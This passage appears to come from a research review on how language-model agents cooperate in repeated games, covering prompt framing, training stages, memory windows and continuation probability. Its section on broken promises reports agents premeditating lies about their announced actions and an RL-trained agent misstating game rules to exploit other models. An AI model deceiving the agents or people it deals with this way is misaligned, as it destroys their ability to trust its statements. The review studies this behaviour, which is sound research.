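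The payoffs also had little influence on most models' opening moves. In another test, mutual cooperation paid 10 points, and defecting earned a player x more points than cooperating, whatever the partner did. The cooperation threshold in that game is x/10, so cooperation is much harder to sustain when x is 9 than when it is 1. Four of the five models still opened with cooperation at least 96% of the time when x was 9, but Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 92% when x was 1 to 10% when x was 9.

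Changing partners should also reduce cooperation, since a partner who is about to leave cannot reciprocate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with human players, who had cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. No model's cooperation rate fell by more than five percentage points when partners changed, though each model played only one game per condition.

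### One added sentence

Some other additions to the prompt had much larger effects. Pal and colleagues tried nine one-sentence additions. "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, which had played Forgiver, defect in every situation. Gemini and GPT-4o stopped cooperating in the first round and continued mutual cooperation only 24% and 30% of the time, down from 100%. GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated in the first round but forgave less afterwards. "Be a saint" made every model cooperate unconditionally except Llama, which played Forgiver. An instruction to exploit the other agent as much as possible made all five models defect almost every time.

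The sentence about maximizing points is the most revealing because it added almost no information about the incentives. The original prompt already stated that the reward was the player's total points. Yet the sentence cut Claude's first-round cooperation from 100% to zero, while halving δ had not changed it. The instruction would also lower the scores of two copies of Claude playing each other, from 3 points each per round to 1.

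This fits the idea that models choose by habit rather than by calculation, but it weakens the claim that the habit is fixed. Training seems to have left Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o with a cooperative default that holds until the prompt sounds competitive. Whoever writes an agent's instructions may therefore influence its cooperation more than the company that trained it or the length of the relationship does.

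The framing results may also explain part of the conflict with the more favourable evidence, because the prompts in the tournaments and donation games stressed the model's own payoff. Pal and colleagues varied δ only under the neutral prompt, so nobody knows whether Claude would have responded to δ if told to maximize its points. Such an instruction is not enough by itself, since GPT-4o mini received one and barely responded to δ.

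### From "nicer than humans" to differences between makers

Early work suggested that language models were generally cooperative. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the partner defected less than 30% of the time, and Fontana and colleagues judged them more cooperative than the people in earlier experiments. A random partner neither rewards cooperation nor punishes defection, so defecting earns more in every round however long the game lasts. Cooperating with such a partner therefore looks more like habit than a response to the future. Llama 3, however, cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its partner never defected.

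Later models differ far more widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models from seven companies playing 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and coordination problems. The models performed similarly in the competitive games, but in the games that measured cooperation, their rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

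| Model line | Cooperation rate, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o 50%, GPT-4.1 39%, GPT-5 6% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 15%, GPT-5 2% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8%, Gemini 2.5 29%, Gemini 3 57% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56%, Gemini 3.1 36% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69%, Claude 4.6 71% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70%, Claude 4.6 72% |

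OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative over successive generations, while Google's became much more cooperative. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not follow these trends, so a model's cooperation rate does not reliably predict its successor's. The horizon cannot easily explain these differences, because it was the same for every model in a given game.

The paper identifies a model's maker as the main predictor of cooperation, ahead of size, reasoning ability and generation, but reports no formal test of this. Averaging individual models' cooperation rates gives 60% for Anthropic, 35% for Google and 30% for OpenAI, a few points above the paper's own company averages. The maker accounts for a little over a third of the variance between these three companies' models. The rest is variation within companies, and the rates for OpenAI's models alone span 52 percentage points.

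The rates also pool very different situations: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a shared resource, a restaurant bill split equally, and a game about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. Every prompt announced the number of rounds. The 16 mostly cheaper models played against fixed strategies, one another and themselves, with five trials of each pairing. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each pairing.

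The two groups therefore faced different partners. In the rounds where the partner's previous move was known, Claude Opus 4.6's partners had just cooperated 72% of the time, compared with 50% for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus cooperated in 68% of those rounds and Haiku in 37%. If Haiku had reacted to each move as it did but met partners as cooperative as Opus's, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, which closes nearly half of the gap. This correction is rough because some partners cooperate more with Opus in response to its cooperation. The contrast between the most and least cooperative models does not depend on the correction, since Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after a partner cooperated, and GPT-5 Nano did so 2% of the time.

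More seriously, the same model can behave quite differently in two experiments. In the neutral test of Pal and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation. In the 25-model comparison it cooperated only 20% of the time, and did so more often after a partner's defection (22%) than after cooperation (14%). Both experiments used neutral letters for the options, but the 25-model comparison sampled answers more randomly and included many other games, and either difference might explain the result. If Llama has a disposition to cooperate, it depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

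### The same models at different stages of training

Comparing different companies' models cannot isolate the effect of training, because the models also differ in size, design and data. A better comparison holds the starting model fixed. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of each of seven small open model families, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters: one after pretraining only, one further trained on example answers, and one trained after that on preferences or rewards.

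One of their games was a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player could pay a cost to benefit the other two. Copies of the same version played 200 rounds, with a stated δ of 0.99 and the last 40 rounds visible. The pretrained versions cooperated 54% of the time, compared with 14% after training on examples and 10% after the final stage. Training therefore greatly reduced cooperation, the opposite of what "nicer than humans" would suggest.

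Liu and colleagues also tested single decisions, keeping the past record the same and changing only the description of the future. They told the models either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. The second prompt also told them that their choice would be visible in future rounds and that the goal was to earn the most points in the long run. In the same three-player game, cooperation averaged 61% with the first prompt and 64% with the second. Training therefore changed cooperation by about 40 percentage points, compared with three for going from no future to a very long one.

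This result is the strongest support for the view, but the two figures come from different kinds of test. In a 200-round game, one player's defection can provoke further defections, so a small difference in how two versions react can grow into a large difference in their average rates, which can't happen in a single decision. Averaged over the three versions, cooperation was 26% in the long games and above 60% in the single decisions, so the two settings are not interchangeable. The pretrained models' 54% also hardly changed with the payoffs and is close to the 50% that random choice between two options would produce. Some of the fall after training may therefore reflect models learning to play the game at all.

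A model's habit of cooperating can also depend on particular words. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, ran 50-round games in which the options were called Cooperate and Defect. Three larger models, asked only for an action, cooperated in every round, even though the prompt named mutual defection as the equilibrium. Llama 3 8B almost always defected. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then estimated how Llama's choice developed across its 32 layers. The estimates favoured defection for the first three quarters of the layers, after which the probability of cooperating rose to 95%, before the final layer reduced it to 39%. By adjusting one component of the model's internal activity, they could move its choice smoothly from near-certain defection to near-certain cooperation.

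The tendency disappeared when neutral labels replaced the words Cooperate and Defect. In 48 other games with neutral labels, none of the four models cooperated unconditionally in any dilemma. The labels cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the five models that Pal and colleagues tested cooperated readily when the options were called L and R.

### Habits that respond to the horizon

A model can have a strong habit of cooperating and still take the future into account. In a control, Pal and colleagues told each model that it would make a single decision, with no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated in none of 50 trials, and Gemini in eight. When the prompt mentioned several rounds, all four had cooperated in the first round at least 82% of the time. Claude's cooperation therefore depended entirely on whether there was a future, but did not vary with how likely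 each further round was. Only Llama, which cooperated in all 50 one-shot trials, behaved as if the horizon were irrelevant.

Models from different makers can also cooperate at different rates and still respond to the horizon. Two models could be 40 percentage points apart at every value of δ while both cooperated far more at high values than at low ones. The comparison of 25 models kept the number of rounds fixed in each game, so it shows how much the models differed under those conditions but not how much each would have changed under others. Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated 56% of the time overall, never cooperated in an announced last round.

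Sensitivity to the horizon may itself come from training. Liu and colleagues tested models in a shared-resource game where players take either a small or a large amount. Describing a long future instead of a final round made the pretrained models choose the small amount 6 percentage points more often. The effect was 14 points after training on example answers and 25 after training on preferences or rewards, though it varied widely between model families. In a public goods game, models trained only on examples contributed slightly more when the prompt described a long future, while those also trained on preferences or rewards contributed slightly less. Whatever the models had learned about the value of a long future in the first game did not carry over to the second.

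## The view that long interaction breeds retaliation and exploitation

A longer future might also do harm. A player with a lot to lose from a breakdown may accept bad terms, and a long relationship leaves a long record of past defections to retaliate against. The first claim comes mostly from game theory, and the second from experiments with language models.

### Unequal terms need a longer future

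In the unequal bargain described earlier, one player defects in every even round and the other keeps cooperating under threat of permanent defection. With the usual payoffs, the exploited player is most tempted to defect in an odd round, when complying is worth 3/(1 − δ²) and defecting is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is better only when δ is at least about 0.84.

Two players can sustain equal cooperation once δ reaches 0.5, but they can sustain this unequal bargain only above 0.84. A longer future therefore adds possible outcomes that are worse for one side. It can also hurt outsiders, as when rival sellers who expect to meet again keep prices high.

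### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose an unequal split without an agreement, using a simple rule that depends only on the previous round. The table gives an example for the usual payoffs. A player's "surplus" is its payoff minus the 1 point it would get from mutual defection.

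| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its previous move | Twice the partner's surplus, minus the extortioner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% | −0.2 | 2 |
| Extortioner cooperated, partner defected | 10% | −0.9 | 9 |
| Extortioner defected, partner cooperated | 60% | +0.6 | −6 |
| Both defected | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows the change from the extortioner's last move to its chance of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance is 0.8, a change of −0.2. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's cooperation rate cannot keep rising or falling. Each number in the last column is −10 times the change beside it, so those numbers must average zero too. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore exactly twice the partner's, whatever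 the partner does.

| Partner's behaviour | Extortioner's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.47 | 1.74 |
| Always defects | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The partner does best by always cooperating, although this earns less than the 3 points of mutual cooperation and gives the extortioner more.

This threat works only if the game is likely to continue. Suppose the extortioner opens by defecting. At δ = 0.9, a partner who always cooperates expects about 19.8 points, compared with 10 from always defecting, and the extortioner expects 36.8. At δ = 0.25, the partner expects only 0.6 points from always cooperating and 1.3 from always defecting. The partner's two options are equal at δ = 0.5, so a longer future makes giving in worthwhile here.

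Press and Dyson concluded that a partner who only adapts towards higher payoffs will accept the extortion. A partner who understands the opponent can do better by refusing to cooperate until the terms improve. The game then resembles an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Refusal makes sense if the extortioner can learn from it. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" strategies can encourage fairness.

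People sometimes give in to extortion. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

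*SODE* includes a similar test of five small open language models. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of four programs, two extortionate and two generous. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which do not reason at length before answering, cooperated about as often with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones. Llama was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Two of the three reasoning models cooperated much more with the generous programs, Qwen3-8B by 53 points and a small DeepSeek model by 33. Against the extortionate programs, the reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection.

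However, cooperating with an extortioner is not always a mistake. The programs in this test could not learn, so a model that refused to cooperate lost points with no chance of getting better terms. Llama still seems to have failed to tell partners apart, since it cooperated somewhat more with the extortionate programs than with the generous ones. All the games were the same length, so the results don't show whether longer games would have made exploitation worse.

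### When agents remember more

Retaliation is a different danger, and the main evidence for it comes from *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from Coopshift, whose first author is also named Liu. *The Memory Curse* tested copies of seven open models in four games while varying the history window, the number of past rounds an agent can see. The windows were 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds, with three runs for each combination of model, game and window.

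The games were:

- a prisoner's dilemma, with R = 200, P = 100 and T = 300;
- a public goods game, in which three players each kept 1 point or paid it into a pool that grew by half before an equal split;
- a traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claimed 2 to 5 points and both received the lower claim, with 2 points added for the lower claimant and 2 subtracted for the higher one (claiming 5 counted as cooperation);
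- a trust game that paid each player 10 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection.

The prompt specified a 99% chance of another round with the same partner. It included instructions to maximize total long-run payoff and to reason briefly in writing before choosing. A δ of 0.99 is far above the cooperation threshold in all four games. The highest threshold is about 0.63, in the trust game.

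The table compares cooperation rates with windows of 2 and 80 rounds.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
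| Llama 4 Scout | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

Liu and colleagues class 18 of the 28 combinations as having a "memory curse". Cooperation fell in all 18, though by only three percentage points for Mistral in the trust game. In the other ten, it stayed at 95% or more with windows of two or more rounds, except that Qwen dipped to 90% in the trust game. The prisoner's dilemma supports the theory least, since five of the seven models cooperated essentially always, whether their window held one past round or 80.

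Having no memory at all was usually worse. With a window of zero, six of the seven models cooperated about 5% of the time or less in the trust game, as expected when nobody can reward or punish past behaviour. Even a fairly short record could reduce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 85% of the time with a window of three rounds but 36% with five.

Some of the averages come from runs that differed widely. Llama 4 Scout's 46% average in the public goods game has a standard deviation of 24 points across three runs. An early defection may lead to lasting retaliation in one run, while another run with the same settings stays cooperative.

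The study's main limitation is that it held δ constant. It therefore shows that a long past can outweigh a long future, but not that a longer future does harm. Testing that would require varying δ while keeping the history window fixed. In practice, a longer future may also bring a longer history, because an agent that keeps its full transcript sees more past rounds as the relationship continues. But a developer can shorten the window without shortening the relationship.

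### Why a longer record lowers cooperation

Liu and colleagues first looked for a cause in 378,000 explanations written by the agents. They counted forward-looking terms such as "future" and "mutual benefit", and backward-looking or defensive ones such as "pattern" and "risk". With a window of 80, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the counted terms in the ten stable combinations and 34% in the other 18. In a separate count, long windows reduced cooperative language much more than they increased defensive language. In GPT-OSS-20B's explanations, cooperative words fell from 36 to 15 per thousand, while defensive words fell from 14 to 13. These counts can't establish a cause, since agents that are already cooperating have more cooperation to write about.

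Liu and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the record. In the trust game, they kept the window at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated.

| Cooperation rate in the trust game | 80 real rounds | 78 invented, 2 real | Window of 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 97% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2% | 88% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% | 84% | 51% |
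| Mistral 7B | 35% | 45% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 36% | 29% |

The length of the prompt therefore cannot explain the decline. All five models cooperated more with the invented record than with a window of two rounds, which suggests that a long record of good behaviour encourages cooperation. Real records, however, contained defections. With 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones, cooperation fell back to between 11% and 32%.

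Another experiment paired an agent that saw two past rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the short memory cooperated more in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. However, that agent was always Player 1, and the game's payoffs depend on the player's role, which may account for part of the gap. Results varied in the public goods game. With GPT-OSS-20B, one short-memory agent cooperated 38% of the time, while its two long-memory partners cooperated 5% of the time. With Llama 4 Scout, groups that combined short-memory and long-memory agents cooperated slightly more than groups in which every agent had a short memory.

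Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on 1,751 forward-looking explanations from the public goods game. With a window of 80, its cooperation rate rose from 50% to 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma. They had selected the examples for their reasoning style, not for the action chosen, but 98% ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate. The traveler's dilemma is the best evidence against mere copying, because its cooperative option had a different label from the one used in training. Testing the trained model against a partner who always defects, or at a low δ, would help show whether it had learned to weigh the future.

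In the final experiment, agents gave only an action, without written reasoning. With a window of 80, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the trust game without written reasoning and in only 7% of rounds with it. But the paper highlights each model's most affected game, and the average difference was smaller. Across all 28 combinations, moving from a window of 2 to one of 80 reduced cooperation from 77% to 50% with written reasoning, and from 75% to 60% without it. Written reasoning seems to make the problem worse, but it is not the only cause, since GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 97% to 25% without it.

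### Broken promises in repeated games

Agents that talk to each other can also exploit a partner's trust. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five for ten rounds. Each round, every agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action, and then privately chose what to do. The agents then saw all announcements, actions and payoffs, and rated one another's trustworthiness. Those ratings appeared in their prompts for the next round.

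The table shows how often an agent's action differed from its announcement in the first and tenth rounds, in groups running on a single model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bill split equally | 90% → 92% | 100% → 21% | 96% → 98% |
| Bar that is pleasant only if under half go | 46% → 43% | 39% → 27% | 100% → 99% |
| Lake that collapses if the group overfishes | 86% → 71% | 95% → 41% | 31% → 7% |
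| Someone must volunteer or all lose | 10% → 33% | 60% → 58% | 98% → 70% |
| Public goods | 97% → 5% | 100% → 8% | 89% → 90% |
| Reward set by the lowest effort | 57% → 11% | 0% → 0% | 72% → 10% |

Averaged over the 18 combinations, the rate of broken announcements fell from 70% in the first round to 44% in the tenth. The rate rose sharply only for GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game. Repetition therefore reduced lying overall, but lying remained very common in several games.

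Where lying was most common, the private plan had already described the lie in more than 90% of cases. Shi and colleagues call this premeditation, but caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The planning prompt also had the agent state separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

Broken promises were sometimes harmless. In the restaurant game, each player orders a cheap or an expensive meal, and everyone earns 3 points if all order cheaply but 2 if all order expensively. Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 points on average. GPT-5.2 agents did the opposite and earned 2. Greater honesty also sometimes failed to bring cooperation. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 agents came to announce their actions truthfully, but their earnings settled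 near 5 points, which is what players earn when nobody contributes. Claude agents also became more honest, and their earnings rose from 5 to 6.07 out of a possible 7.5.

Agents earned very different amounts when models were mixed. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 points per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, while they averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other models treat them as cheap talk, meaning non-binding statements that carry no penalty. But when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT-5.2 agents about 1.53. A fixed tendency to trust announcements does not easily explain that reversal.

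The payoff gaps appeared in the first round, before the agents had any shared history. Long interaction therefore did not cause this exploitation, although ten rounds did not remove it. Shi and colleagues tested only one game length, and their prompts did not say how many rounds would follow, so the agents had little basis for weighing the future.

Training can also produce an agent that exploits others by making false statements. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a repeated game in which two agents compare hands of rock, paper or scissors and then divide ten coins, which are worth more to the agent with the winning hand. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that score well, misstated which hand beats which and claimed to have the winning one. In the published examples, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B each accepted the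 false claim, though single conversations cannot show how often this would happen.

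## Do models respond to the length of the future or only to its mention?

A model that cooperates more in a repeated game than in a one-off game could be reacting to the prompt's mention of later rounds, to the larger number of rounds it can expect, or to δ crossing the threshold above which cooperation is in its interest. An experiment that compares a single round with δ = 0.9 changes all three at once, so even a very large difference in cooperation doesn't show which one caused it.

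Game theory predicts that mentioning later rounds that have no chance of happening will not affect cooperation. Raising δ from just below the cooperation threshold to just above it should make cooperation the better choice against a partner who plays grim trigger. Raising it further should matter only to players who are unsure how their partner will play.

### Dal Bó's experiment with models as subjects

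Zheng and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, put six models through Dal Bó's student experiment. They based the prompts closely on the original instructions, telling each model that it was an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, and would earn a dollar for every 200 points. They used the first of Dal Bó's two sets of payoffs (100, 65, 35 and 10), for which δ* is 0.54 and cooperation is risk dominant when δ is at least 0.67. Each session had 24 agents, four copies of each model. As in the original, half of the sessions used dice and half a known horizon, with the same values.

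| Cooperation rate | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 99% | 38% | 25% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 65% | 66% | 25% | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 48% | 37% | 22% | 38% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 14% | 13% | 25% | 21% |
| o1 | 3% | 9% | 4% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
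| *Average of the models* | 33% | 38% | 38% | 16% | 21% | 24% |
| *People, in Dal Bó's study* | 9% | 27% | 38% | 10% | 10% | 21% |

(The averages are the published ones. Weighting the six models equally gives 41% at δ = 0.5 and 37% at 0.75.)

A match with a continuation probability of zero (δ = 0) lasts exactly one round, so it has the same incentives as a match with one announced round. People treated the two alike, but the models cooperated on average 33% of the time when δ = 0 and 16% when the prompt announced a single round. Almost all of this gap comes from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated in all 32 decisions when δ = 0 and in 12 of 32 when a single round was announced. For Claude 3.7, the counts were 20 and 8 of 32. The other four models averaged about 9% in both cases.

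Half of the dice sessions ran the three values of δ in descending order, so some agents reached δ = 0 after playing longer matches and might have kept cooperating out of habit. Habit cannot explain Claude 3.5's result, because the model also cooperated every time when δ = 0 came first.

Claude 3.5 does not seem to have been responding to the value of later rounds. At δ = 0.75 it cooperated 99% of the time, although a third of the agents were copies of o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which almost always defected. A player who cares about later rounds has reason to punish such partners, since unconditional cooperation gives them no incentive to change. Adding a continuation rule seems to have switched Claude 3.5 from frequent defection to unconditional cooperation, whatever the probability of another round.

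Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 crosses both the cooperation threshold and the point of risk dominance, so theory predicts more cooperation. People's cooperation rate rose by ten percentage points, Claude 3.7's rose by less than one, and the other five models' rates fell. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more at δ = 0.5 than at δ = 0, but theory does not predict this increase because both values of δ are below the threshold.

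This is the clearest evidence that models ignore the threshold, but it has weaknesses. Against a grim trigger partner, a player at δ = 0.5 can expect 130 points from cooperating and 135 from defecting, so the wrong choice loses only 5 points. Comparing δ = 0 with δ = 0.75 is a better test, because defecting is 35 points better at 0 and cooperating is 55 points better at 0.75 (260 against 205). Between those values, GPT-4o's cooperation rose by only 5 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3's by 10, and with 32 decisions at δ = 0, either rise could be chance.

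The cooperation rates also cover all rounds of a match. Longer matches contain more rounds after a model's partner has defected, so a model could open more cooperatively at δ = 0.75 and still have a lower average. First-round rates would avoid this problem. Finally, a model playing a student may predict what a student would choose, which may differ from what it would choose as an agent working for someone.

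Older models seem to have been equally unresponsive. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes an experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which two GPT-3.5 agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with varying values of δ and of the reward for cooperating. The agents cooperated often, and neither variable made much difference. In later work on the same game, Kasberger and colleagues found that both variables affected the behavior of people and of simple learning algorithms, which start with no information about the game and learn only from the points they earn. People and even very simple programs can therefore learn the value of a longer future from experience, whereas GPT-3.5 had only the prompt to work from.

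### A large effect of repetition, none of δ

Newer models respond strongly to repetition itself. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma (with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0), a traveler's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game. The prompts left out the games' names and instructed each model to maximize its own total points. Every combination of models played three times. To compare the games, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that players earn 0 if all defect and 1 if all cooperate.

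In one-off games, the average cooperation rate was 0.07, and only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated often. When the same players met repeatedly and the prompt gave δ as 0.8, the average rose to 0.59.

Tewolde and colleagues then calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best. They started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of whichever ones scored higher against the current mix. The average reached 0.99 in the repeated games and fell to 0.02 in the one-off games. Repetition therefore changed which behaviour scored higher, from defection to cooperation. This doesn't show that any model adjusted to δ, because the calculation reused the results of games already played and changed only the mix of models.

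The rise from 0.07 to 0.59 also came with all three changes: the prompt mentioned later rounds, the expected length went from one round to five, and δ = 0.8 is above the cooperation threshold in all four games. But the thresholds differ, and the games can be compared using the published payoffs.

| Game | δ* | One-off | Repeated, δ = 0.8 | Repeated, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
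| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Public goods | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Trust game | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Models did not consistently cooperate more in games where δ was further above the threshold. The margin was largest in the traveler's dilemma, but they cooperated far less there than in the trust game, where δ = 0.8 leaves the smallest margin. The games differ in other ways that probably matter more. The traveler's dilemma has four options instead of two, and the public goods game has a third player. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of both, even when the game was repeated. Still, nothing here suggests that the models were calculating how far δ was above the threshold.

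Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ, but only in the prisoner's dilemma. The average score was 0.86 at δ = 0.7, 0.77 at 0.8 and 0.84 at 0.9. All six models scored lowest at the middle value, so there is no consistent trend as δ increases.

This is what theory would predict for reasonably trusting players. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperation can be an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 and is risk dominant from 0.67, so the three values, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, are above both thresholds. If the partner plays either grim trigger or permanent defection, cooperating first is worthwhile when the chance of grim trigger is at least 43% at δ = 0.7, 25% at 0.8 and 11% at 0.9. A model that puts the chance at one half should therefore cooperate at all three values, and only a more suspicious one would have a reason to change its choice as δ changes.

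The test was also weak because only the continuation probability stated in the prompt, δ, changed. Every repeated game ran for 15 rounds, and Tewolde and colleagues gave later rounds less weight when calculating scores. If games actually continued with probability δ = 0.7 after each round, fewer than 1% would reach round 15. The prompt included the number of rounds played so far, so in later rounds the models had good reason to doubt the stated probability.

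GPT-5.2 consistently defected in the one-off games, but when Anwar and Georgalos paired it with people in repeated games at δ = 0.8, it opened with cooperation in at least nine out of ten games. They did not vary δ either, so the difference could come from the mention of later rounds or from their value.

### Changing partners

A player can also face many future rounds without facing the same partner in them. Gao and Raffo compared 100-round games against a fixed partner with games in which they told the model in the prompt that its partner would change. A player with changing partners should treat each round as a one-off game if new partners do not learn what happened before.

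People partly followed this pattern, cooperating about half as often when partners changed. The five small open models did not, and as a group they cooperated slightly less with fixed partners than with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both games, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both. Gemma 7B's cooperation fell from 93% to 88% when partners changed, while Phi Mini's rose from 28% to 50% and Llama 3.1 8B's rose somewhat.

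Later rounds with the same partner have no value when partners change, so a model that responds to the future should cooperate more with a fixed partner. Phi cooperated less, but the two conditions differed in more than the prompt. With a fixed partner, both agents saw the full history and could retaliate, so Phi's lower rate may come from a long run of retaliation set off by one defection. This could not happen with changing partners, because the model played against an agent that had no memory.

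The prompt also described each model as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", which does little to encourage calculation. The result is also weak evidence about larger models, some of which stopped cooperating when Pal and colleagues told them they would make only one decision.

### Which tests cross the threshold

The apparent conflict between these studies depends heavily on the δ values they used. The table gives these values for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the two thresholds that follow from each study's payoffs.

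| Study | δ tested | δ* | Risk dominant from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No trend |
| Pal and colleagues | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Two of five models cooperated less at lower δ |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | 0.25, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Gemini 2.5 Flash almost stopped cooperating at 0.25; GPT-4o mini did not |
| Zheng and colleagues | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.67 | No clear rise above the threshold |

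Tewolde and colleagues note that their flat result replicates Pal and colleagues' finding. But apart from separate one-off games, neither study tested a value below the cooperation threshold, so a model that applied the theory correctly and expected its partner to cooperate could have produced the same result. Other experiments can't rule this out because each used a single high value. Liu and colleagues used 0.99, and Anwar and Georgalos used 0.8 with payoffs that put the threshold at 0.35.

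The lowest value that Pal and colleagues tested, 0.5, is exactly at the cooperation threshold but below the point of risk dominance. The two models that responded, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, changed most between 0.8 and 0.5, where a player unsure of its partner should become more cautious. This could be a coincidence, because they tested no values in between.

Only two of the studies varied the chance of another round across the threshold in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their results differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded strongly in Payne and Alloui-Cros's study, while none of the six models that Zheng and colleagues tested showed a similar response. The two studies have no model in common. Their prompts also differed, since Payne and Alloui-Cros told each model to maximize its score, whereas Zheng and colleagues gave each the role of a paid student. Zhu and colleagues also crossed a threshold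 in their donation games, but they varied a discount factor instead of a real chance of another round.

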